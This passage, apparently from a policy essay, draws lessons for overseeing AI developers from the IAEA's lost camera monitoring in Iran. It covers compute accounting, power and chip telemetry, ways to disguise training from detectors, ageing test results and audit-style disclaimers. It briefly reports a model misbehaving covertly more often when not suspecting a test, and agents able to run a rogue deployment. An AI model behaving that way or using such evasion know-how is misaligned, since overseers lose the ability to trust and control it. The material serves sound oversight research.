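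The cameras stored their recordings locally and did not regularly send data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Under the agency's standard practice, inspectors had to service such equipment and replace its storage media at least every three months. The work was due by around 24 August, but Iran had not allowed it by then. On 12 September, Grossi and Iran's new atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, agreed that inspectors could do the work and that the used media would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides. According to the IAEA, inspectors did the work between 20 and 22 September, about four weeks late, at every location except one.

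### The missing storage unit at Karaj

The exception was a centrifuge parts workshop at Karaj. An apparent sabotage attack damaged it on 23 June 2021, the day before the arrangement lapsed, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran removed the agency's four cameras and did not let inspectors see them until 4 September. Three days later, the IAEA reported that one camera was destroyed, one was severely damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's storage unit and recorder were missing. The inspectors recovered the storage media from the other three and sealed them without examining them, so they did not know whether the recordings were readable.

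An unnamed Iranian official said that the sabotage had also destroyed the storage unit, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that Grossi doubted the unit had simply vanished. Whether or not it was destroyed, the agency did not have the recording.

Iran then refused to let inspectors install new cameras, once in September and twice in October. It argued that the September agreement, which covered "the identified equipment", did not include Karaj. It also said that its security services were investigating whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras. The IAEA reported in November that Grossi had rejected this idea because the agency checks its cameras on delivery and tracks them from then on.

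Work at Karaj had apparently resumed in the meantime. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*, officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had made parts for about 170 centrifuges there since August. Iran runs centrifuges in linked groups called cascades, and its full cascades of advanced models held 164 to 174 machines at the time. If the officials were right, Iran made enough parts for about one such cascade while the agency had no cameras in the workshop.

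The two sides settled the dispute on 15 December. The IAEA agreed to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera in the presence of inspectors, and Iran agreed to have new cameras installed at Karaj by the end of the month. This arrangement addressed the security objection without giving Iran control of the cameras used for recording. An AI developer that distrusts an evaluator's monitoring software could similarly examine a separate copy in the evaluator's presence.

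### What the recordings could have rebuilt

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the agency to remove all of this equipment, including 27 cameras. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes the step as retaliation for a resolution by the agency's governing board. Inspectors stored the equipment under seal at the sites where it had operated. By then the sealed recordings covered about fifteen and a half months, with a gap at Karaj.

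An invented example shows how inspectors could have used the recordings. Suppose they counted 1,000 rotor tubes in February 2021, and the recordings show the workshops making 600 more by June 2022. If Iran declares 1,600 and the inspectors can find 1,600, the figures match. Now suppose two months of recordings are missing from a workshop that can make 60 tubes a month. The figures still seem to match, but Iran could have made another 120 tubes and hidden them. Another count would not rule this out, because inspectors can count only the tubes they can find.

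The IAEA drew a similar distinction on 9 June 2022. Because of the losses at Karaj, it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about rotor tubes and bellows, but with the surviving recordings it could still have checked whether Iran's declarations were consistent with everything else it knew. It thought such a check might remain possible if it could reinstall its equipment within three to four weeks. After a longer interruption, it would need much stricter inspections.

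Five months later the equipment was still in storage. The IAEA reported that by then it would have had to confirm the "integrity, comprehensiveness and accuracy" of the recordings. These criteria are close to the three tests of authenticity, completeness and accuracy. The agency would also have needed all of Iran's related records and extra inspections to check them. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), an American research group, called sifting through the footage an enormous task.

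Even a perfect set of recordings would have covered only the places where the agency had cameras. In February 2021 Iran also stopped allowing the short-notice visits that help inspectors look for undeclared work. If Iran had made centrifuge parts in a workshop the agency did not know about, the recordings would not have shown it.

The agency's published assessments became steadily more pessimistic:

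| Date of IAEA report | The agency's assessment |
|---|---|
| 23 February 2021 | The arrangement should let it resume full monitoring if Iran returns to the deal |
| 7 September 2021 | Its confidence, already declining, has "significantly further declined" since 24 August |
| 17 November 2021 | The arrangement has helped, but repeated extensions are making continuity harder to restore |
| 9 June 2022 | It can still check Iran's declarations for consistency if the interruption is short |
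| 7 September 2022 | Even complete and accurate recordings would leave "considerable challenges" |
| 10 November 2022 | A new baseline would take considerable time and be uncertain, increasingly so as the gap lengthens |
| 31 May 2025 | It has lost continuity on centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and cannot restore it |

Most of this decline came from events the recordings didn't cover. They could still have shown what happened in the monitored workshops until June 2022, but by 2025 Iran had gone nearly three years without the cameras, so the recordings could show little about its current stock. Similarly, if an AI developer sealed sixteen months of transcripts and then stopped logging, an overseer who opened the archive three years later could learn a lot about the old models but almost nothing about the one in use.

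### Uranium, the attacks and the position in 2026

The IAEA kept a much better account of Iran's enriched uranium than of its centrifuges, because inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly and measured the product. In May 2025 the agency put the total at 9,247.6 kilograms of enriched uranium, with only a small proportion based on Iran's own estimates. In the same report, it said it had lost its knowledge about the centrifuges.

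Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its inspectors. By September it had also lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium, according to a passage quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September that set out procedures for inspections at all declared facilities. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November.

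The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the start of June but had no access to any other declared facility during that reporting period, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attacks began, and had verified nearly all of that amount. A year later, the agency could not say how much of the uranium remained or where it was.

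### Lessons for sealed AI records

Iran kept the only copies of the recordings. The agency's seals could show that someone had opened a container, but they could not stop Iran from destroying it or refusing to hand it over. Storing the equipment on site also exposed it to the war, since the attacks damaged both Natanz and Khondab. An encrypted copy in Vienna would have avoided most of these risks. A copy of sealed transcripts held outside the company would do the same for an AI overseer.

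The agency also had no control over the condition for opening the recordings. Daily Sabah reported that in December 2021 it was still waiting for diplomats to revive the 2015 deal. An evaluator would be in the same position if a developer promised to open its transcripts once it had settled a lawsuit with a government.

Because storage was limited, Iran could weaken the arrangement without touching a camera. In August 2021, it only had to leave a letter unanswered until the servicing period ran out. AI logs can also be lost without tampering, for instance if the software overwrites the oldest entries when a disk fills up. The developer should have to provide enough storage for the longest restriction the agreement allows, and the overseer should receive an automatic daily signal that recording continues. The agency had no such signal from many of its cameras and had to rely on informal assurances.

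At Karaj, one attack disabled all the cameras in the workshop, and the destroyed camera's recording had no known duplicate. Honest developers also lose data in fires and crashes, so the second copy of a log should be kept on separate machines in a different building. An overseer with that copy would not have to rely on the developer's account of the accident.

Iran also faced no agreed penalty for the gap. It maintained that the September measures were not "legal obligations", and the arrangement did not prevent it from making centrifuge parts without cameras. The board's later resolution put pressure on Iran, which responded by having the remaining cameras removed. An automatic penalty that both sides accept in advance is less likely to provoke that kind of escalation. The agency came close to having such a penalty in January 2022, when production moved away from Karaj. According to the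 IAEA (2022), inspectors sealed the production machines there before removing the cameras, so the workshop could not operate unmonitored. A developer could similarly configure its computers to refuse any training or evaluation job that is not being logged.

### Where the comparison with nuclear inspection fails

If inspectors return to Iran's enrichment sites, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms. They could not tell from a shortfall whether Iran had hidden the material or the bombing had buried it, but they would know roughly how much to look for. Centrifuges are harder to account for because the agency has no recent total. The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) notes that some gaps have lasted too long for the agency to fill completely. Even so, each centrifuge is a physical object that can be in only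 one place.

A developer, by contrast, can copy a model's weights, so a matching hash shows only that one checkpoint is unchanged. If the developer had secretly trained a second copy, the first would show no sign of it, and there is no national inventory of weights to check against.

Nuclear work also leaves physical evidence. In April 2021 the agency took environmental samples at an Iranian enrichment plant and found uranium enriched to up to 63%, slightly above Iran's target. It used commercial satellite images to establish that the heavy water plant at Khondab was still running after Iran had stopped reporting its output. But a chip looks the same before and after a training run, and a satellite image of a data centre cannot show whether the machines inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Training does use chip time and electricity, though, and companies other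 than the developer often have records of both.

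## Counting computation while the records are closed

An overseer that can't read a developer's training records may still be able to work out how much computation the developer performed. It needs to know how many chips the developer had, how long they ran and how heavily they were used. The overseer then subtracts the computation that the developer's declared runs account for, to see whether enough is left over for a large undeclared run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting.

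### Six measurements and who holds them

The account rests on compute telemetry, meaning measurements of how much work the hardware does.

| Measurement | Who holds it | How it could mislead | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Chipmaker, data centre owner | The owner moves chips or leaves a site off the list | The size of the developer's fleet |
| Chip hours (time the chips were active) | Cloud provider or data centre operator | The operator alters the log or assigns hours to the wrong customer | How the developer divides its fleet between projects |
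| Utilisation (share of peak speed the chips reached) | Mostly the developer | Software reports false readings or replays old ones | How efficient its engineers are |
| Power | Electricity supplier, site operator | Some power bypasses the meter, for example from a generator on site | When large runs start and stop |
| Network traffic | Whoever runs the network | Traffic takes a route nobody measures | How the developer spreads a model across chips |
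| Cloud billing | Cloud provider, the developer's accountants | The developer splits work between accounts or providers | What it spends and the prices it pays |

Counting chips is the simplest of these. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Servers around the world could also locate chips by sending them signals and timing the replies, since the delay limits how far away a chip can be. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because so few companies make chips.

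Baker and colleagues consider a list of chips much less sensitive than an account of what the developer did with them. Monthly totals also reveal little. Detailed readings are riskier. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites research that recovered a model's architecture, and even its weights, from the hardware's physical signals. But an overseer needs fairly detailed readings to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the meters' logs at the data centre, where inspectors can read them under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear sites.

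### A worked account

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second. They run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at an average utilisation of 40%. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The total is

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer's declared runs add up to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which leaves about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the unexplained computation is enough to train such a model. It could equally have gone to abandoned runs, small experiments and answering customers' questions, so the overseer would have to ask how it was used.

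The overseer can count chips and days quite accurately, so most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation.

| Average utilisation | Total computation (FLOP) | Left after the declared runs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 × 10^25 | None; the declared runs would not fit |
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 | 0.4 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 7.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |

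Raising the assumed utilisation from 40% to 45% increases the estimated total by an eighth but the unexplained gap by almost two-thirds. If the true utilisation is below about 38.6%, the gap is smaller than the European threshold. An overseer who reports a gap should therefore also report the range of utilisation used to calculate it.

According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation varies from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, although training runs commonly reach around 50%. A developer with something to hide would want the overseer to accept a low figure. At 40% utilisation, the declared runs would take 34.7 million of the 43.2 million available chip hours, but at 50% they would take only 27.8 million. If the overseer accepts 40% when the truth is 50%, the developer gains about 7 million chip hours it never has to explain.

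Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the overseer assume a high utilisation, close to the best achieved on similar work. This makes it hard to hide a run but is unfair to an honest developer with average engineers, because the computation it reports will fall short of the overseer's estimate. They suggest helping such a developer become more efficient, which would also lower its electricity bill.

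The two sides must also agree on which operations to count. Chips often repeat a calculation during training because that is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory. A declaration based on the model's design normally counts each operation once, while a measurement of the hardware includes the repeats. Each training step consists of a forward pass, in which the model processes the data, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation. If the chips repeat every forward pass once, they perform four units of work for every three in the declaration. The declared 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP would then take about 6.7 × 10^25 on the hardware, which is more than the measured total. An overseer who compared a hardware total with a design-based declaration could accuse an honest company of hiding a model.

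### Checking the account against electricity

Suppose the same site draws 28 megawatts on average, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers, network and cooling. Over 90 days (2,160 hours), the site would use about 60 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If the electricity supplier bills for 60 GWh, the declared inventory is plausible. If it bills for 90 GWh, the site may contain nearly 10,000 more chips than the developer listed.

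Electricity use is a better guide to how much equipment is running than to how much it computes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that Nvidia A100 chips use per operation. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because less precise number formats need far less energy. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, almost entirely because of the numbers the chip was multiplying. A developer could therefore do its declared work with less energy, use the saved energy for hidden work, and keep its total electricity use looking normal.

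The researchers calculated how much work a cheat could hide this way if the overseer had a perfect meter and had confirmed the number format of the declared work. In the worst case, the overseer could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler format that the chip processes twice as fast. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since combining all the conditions that favour a cheat may not be possible in any single schedule. But in a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run.

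The worst case fell to 0.059 under much stricter conditions. The overseer had to repeat the declared work on its own hardware and know the clock speed of the developer's chips. The researchers also assumed that the hidden work resembled the language-model computation they had measured, and that the chips had been active throughout. Nobody has yet deployed a way to read the clock speed from outside, and without that reading the worst case stays at about 1.

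At full speed, the illustrative site could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 5.9% of that is about 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips of one model and give no figure for a whole facility. They also read the energy from the chips' own counters, and a meter on the power cable would add uncertainty.

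### What the totals leave out

An overseer cannot tell from a total in FLOP what data the developer used, what the work was for or how the resulting model behaves. If a developer trained one model on virology papers and another on cookery books, using the same chips for the same number of days, the overseer would see identical accounts.

Small runs can also fall within the margin of error. An error of 1% in the illustrative account is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and a developer could remove a model's safeguards with far less additional training than that. Baker and colleagues limit most of their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. An overseer worried about a specific small change needs the training records or the model itself.

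### Telling training from inference

Overseers would learn more from the unexplained 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if they could separate training, which changes a model, from inference, which only uses it. Three groups of experiments in 2026 tested whether this separation is possible at different distances from the chip.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, that detects whether chips are training. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulations and video processing. The classifier was correct in 98.2% of cases, and it wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training.

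That error rate can make most alarms false when training jobs are rare. If a data centre ran 1,000 inference jobs and 10 training jobs in a month, the classifier would find nearly all the training jobs but would also raise about 30 false alarms, so roughly three of every four alarms would be wrong. An overseer could use the alarms to decide where to look next, but could not treat a single alarm as proof.

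Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work, improving both the classifier and the disguises over five rounds. Their original classifier missed some disguises completely. After they retrained it on other disguises, it recognised most of the new ones, but its detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% when the disguise exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked. On machines with several chips, it detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training. This result is more relevant to a frontier developer because large models need many chips.

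All of this depends on genuine readings, but whoever runs the machine controls the software that collects them and could invent readings or replay a recording of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. It relied heavily on the distinctive pattern of power use when training updates the weights.

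Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. A classifier retrained without examples of the disguise being tested caught at least 99% of runs that used three of them, but only 48% to 88% of runs that used the fourth. They raised that to at least 98% by adding a rule specifically to detect the weight update. The probe is harder to fool than software, but somebody has to install and guard it. At a site with 20,000 chips, an overseer could probably afford to fit probes only to a sample.

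A meter on the power supply of the whole site would be much cheaper. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a quieter phase in which they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. Using only two meter readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a large training run.

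They also tested eight ways to hide the rhythm. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but the program still detected 87% of the runs when it combined a full day of samples. In a small training experiment, a model using this disguise needed 93% more computation to learn as much.

These results are promising, but the power data came from a simulation rather than a real facility. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part of the simulation themselves and did not check it against real power traces. Any other work with a regular cycle, including large batches of inference, could set off the detector. A developer could also smooth its power draw with batteries, at some cost. If the developer is allowed to do some training, the overseer would still not know which run it had detected or how large it was.

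### Reports from clouds, owners and chips

The reliability of any of these measurements depends on who reports them. When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider is the most convenient source because it already bills by the chip hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines whether providers could keep records, verify customers' identities, classify their work and count their computation for a regulator. A provider also controls the underlying machine, so a customer can't easily forge the chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses.

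Providers have a commercial reason to protect a large customer, and each sees only its own share of the customer's computation. If the developer in the worked account spread the unexplained 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP evenly across four providers, each would see 3 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) compares this with splitting bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit, and proposes that providers share information to detect it. An overseer that received every provider's total could add them up.

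When a developer owns its data centres, it controls the chip logs, the network and the machines. Outsiders still have some evidence, since the chipmaker knows what it sold and the electricity supplier knows how much power it delivered. To measure chip hours, the overseer would need its own equipment on site. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the unit that supplies each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. An access agreement could at least require the developer to keep sending its electricity bills and monthly chip hours during a restriction, because neither exposes the contents of a training run.

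Chips could also report their own activity. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that measurements backed by the hardware would give an overseer more confidence that a report came from a particular chip. The chip would sign each report using attestation, as an enclave does. It could also keep hashed snapshots of the model's weights, as Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. This approach would work the same way in rented and privately owned data centres, but the reports' reliability would depend on the chip resisting attack by its owner, who has unlimited physical access to it.

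Some of these tools are already in everyday use:

- Data centres have electricity meters, and cloud providers issue bills by the chip hour.
- Nvidia chips provide the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used.
- Cloud providers collect general data about their customers' work, according to Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

Companies adopted these tools to run their businesses, and an overseer would need a legal power or an agreement to see the results. From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States had a broader reporting rule under an executive order, which required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

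The rest is still being researched or has only been proposed. Rahman and Tajdari list three things a chip-based system would still need: a way to read the counters that the owner can't tamper with, signed delivery of the readings, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. In November 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that such tamper-resistant readings do not yet exist. Power meters outside the developer's control are closer to practical use because they require no new chips, but the facility-level method has not been tried on a real site.

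### When one large run no longer explains a new capability

Compute accounts are most informative when a developer gains a major new capability by training one large model from scratch, but developers increasingly have other ways to gain such capabilities.

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, so a monitor may see long stretches of apparent inference with short bursts of training. The facility-level detector looks for chips that train in step, so it may miss a run organised differently. Reinforcement learning can also build on an existing model. If the developer in the worked account used 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP to teach last year's declared model to break into networks, the unexplained computation could cover that run twice, and the run would reach only half the European threshold for a new model.

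Distributed training makes it harder to decide which sites matter. Scher and Thiergart point out that several small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could train one large model together, even though an overseer might want to ignore sites of that size. Under the worked account's assumptions, one such site could perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that a group of 128, for example, has fast internal links but a slow connection to everything else. Users' questions and the model's answers would still get through, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training would not. Inspectors could check this limit without reading any of the developer's code.

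A developer may need no new training if it uses heavy inference, letting an existing model work longer on each problem or running many copies at once. As a rough rule, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token it produces. A model with 100 billion active parameters could therefore produce about 60 trillion tokens with the unexplained 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would keep about 77,000 AI agents each writing 100 tokens a second continuously for the full 90 days. The developer could have used them to search for software flaws or speed up its own research without creating a new model that anyone could find.

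*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as these methods improve. An overseer can prepare by asking the developer to declare separate totals for categories such as training, experiments, customer use and the developer's own agents. A sudden rise in the use of internal agents would then show up in the totals even if the developer had trained nothing new. Much of the monitoring equipment would be the same. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, notes that monitoring the energy of individual inferences uses the same telemetry as monitoring chip power.

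## What an overseer may conclude while access is restricted

Suppose a developer stops giving an evaluator access to its transcripts and monitoring records on 1 March. The evaluator keeps everything it verified before that date, and it may still receive the site's electricity bills and records of chip hours. It must decide which of its earlier conclusions it can still support, and for how long.

### A dated register of claims

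On the day access narrows, the overseer should write down the last state it verified itself, including the hash of the model it tested, the model's tools and standing instructions, the monitor's settings, and the latest root of each log. It should also list any requests the developer has not answered. An evaluator that works on the developer's laptops may lose its notes along with its access, so it should keep this record elsewhere if the agreement allows.

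The overseer should then list each safety claim it has relied on. The entries below are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence and its date | Events that would make it out of date | Sources that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model breaks into a protected network in under 20% of runs | The evaluator's own test of one checkpoint, 10 February | Further training, a new tool | Tests of the released model |
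| The monitor covers every agent used inside the company | Settings and logs the evaluator read, 20 February | A new kind of agent, a changed threshold | Staff interviews, incident reports |
| The developer has trained no larger model | Compute account up to 28 February | Unexplained computation above an agreed limit | Chip hours, electricity bills |
| Managers follow the company's release rule | Minutes of one release, 15 January | The next release, a change to the rule | Staff interviews, published documents |

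An overseer should date a conclusion by its evidence, which can be much older than the report containing it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covered the period to 15 July, so even its latest evidence was a month old.

Writing down the evidence for a claim also shows when that evidence is weak. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development to be very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. An overseer who had recorded only "very low risk" would not know which evidence to recheck six months later.

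Brundage and colleagues similarly want each audit certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. Even a relaxed filter or a new rule about which model answers which users could be material. During a restriction, the overseer may not hear about such changes, so every claim also needs an expiry date.

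That date should depend on how quickly the subject changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing each training run or release as it happens, and monitoring a deployed model's behaviour continuously. On that basis, the claim about the release rule might last six months, or until the next release if that comes sooner, but the claim about the monitor might last only a few weeks.

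The remaining sources can extend some of these dates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR occasionally tests released models without the developer's involvement, as it did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such tests can also be easier to publish. A comparison of developers' practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, reports that OpenAI let evaluators publish independent tests of the released GPT-5 without approval, but required approval for their pre-release findings. Staff can mention changes the overseer has not seen, if they feel safe enough to talk. Incident reports cover only what somebody noticed and decided to report, and telemetry covers only the amount of computation.

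### How quickly a test result ages

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* days, a result that is *t* days old understates the frontier by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months.

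| Age of the result | Understatement if the length doubles every four months | Understatement if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| One year | 8 times | 17 times |

For example, if the best model could complete two-hour tasks on 1 March, the best model on 1 September could probably complete tasks of about six to eight hours.

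This calculation may be wrong for a particular developer, because the trend follows the best models from the whole industry, while a single company advances in steps. The old result may still be exactly right if the developer has trained nothing since March, and the trend estimate may be far too low if it has introduced a much better model. The trend also comes largely from software tasks, so it is a poor guide to a model's knowledge of pathogens or whether it deceives its users.

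A developer's claim about its models can go out of date within weeks. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as its most capable model and the one it used most internally. On 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in scores on many tests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says the new model had been available inside the company for at least six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's staff therefore had it by about 24 February, so the description of Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model was out of date before the end of that month.

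An overseer should use the trend to decide when a result needs replacing, but should not present an extrapolation as a measurement. It could write: "We last tested this developer's best model on 1 March, when it completed two-hour tasks. We do not know the current figure. If the developer has kept pace with the industry, the figure is now about six to eight hours."

### Why tests of public models are a weak substitute

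The overseer can still buy access to the developer's public models and test them, but the developer may have better ones. The essay *Model access for third parties* ranks the causes of this gap by severity, beginning with models the developer never releases, then delays before release, then the safeguards on public versions.

Anthropic disclosed an example of the most serious kind in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reports that the company's unreleased "Model 2" is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Staff use both models heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The article also says the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity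 incidents. An outsider who tested only the public models could not have discovered that Model 2 existed.

Delays matter even when a model eventually reaches the public. Delaney and colleagues found that frontier companies normally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company.

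Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that query limits may leave evaluators with too few runs for a statistically sound result. A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3 in which researchers removed the parts of the model's reasoning in which it speculated about being tested. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning as it worked, which ordinary users cannot do.

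If a developer's public model can break into a protected network, the overseer can conclude that the developer has at least that capability in-house, but the overseer learns little about the internal models if the public one fails.

With enough access, an overseer can learn much of what a developer's public products don't reveal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested each company's most capable internal models and received private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR could not have reached that conclusion from the public products alone, because the conclusion also depended on what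 the companies let agents do internally and how closely the companies monitored them.

### How financial auditors report what they could not see

*International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* gives financial auditors standard wording for incomplete evidence. Auditors call a gap in their access a scope limitation. If management imposes one, the auditor must ask management to remove it, take the matter to the company's board if management refuses, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If the auditor finds enough evidence elsewhere, there is no limitation to report.

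Otherwise, the auditor considers what errors the missing evidence might have revealed. If the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the matter. If the errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws or issues a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor has no opinion on the accounts. Pervasive errors are broadly those that could affect many parts of the accounts, a substantial share of them, or something fundamental to readers' understanding. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) keeps the same definition.

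The American rules are firmer when the client causes the problem. Under *AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly restricts the audit. Evidence lost to a company's own retention policy may also count as a scope limitation.

An AI overseer could apply this to the invented network test with the missing runs, in which it counted 24 break-ins in the 160 runs it could read. If only nine more runs had been missing and all of them had succeeded, the rate would be 33 out of 169, or 19.5%, so the overseer could still confirm that it was below 20%. With ten missing, the worst case would be 34 out of 170, exactly 20%, and it could not. With forty missing, the overseer should issue a disclaimer:

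"We express no opinion on whether the model is below the 20% threshold. We could not examine 40 of the 200 runs, and their results could put the rate anywhere between 12% and 32%."

A qualified opinion would suit a broader claim with a limited gap in the evidence. Suppose an evaluator confirms that the developer followed its testing procedure in four areas but cannot see the records for a fifth, chemistry. The evaluator could write, "Except for the possible effects of anything the chemistry records might show, the developer followed its published testing procedure." The PCAOB rejects the vaguer wording "except for the limitation on our scope" because the reader needs to know what might be wrong with the accounts. The international standard also rules out "subject to" as too weak.

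Auditors can sometimes disclaim an opinion on a company's results for the year but give a clean opinion on its financial position at year-end. Similarly, an evaluator who regains access on 1 September and tests the current model could vouch for that model while giving no opinion on what the developer's agents did over the summer.

Apollo Research did something close to issuing a disclaimer in early 2026. It received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, twelve days before release, and decided that the experiments it needed would take too long, so it gave no formal assessment. This account comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model and spot-checked by its author. Giving no assessment seems better than publishing a few hurried tests that readers might mistake for approval.

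AI evaluators will find it harder than financial auditors to decide what is material. Auditors can measure an inventory misstatement in dollars, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review.

### Stating a level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues, in a project led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is.

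| Level | What the auditor relies on | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
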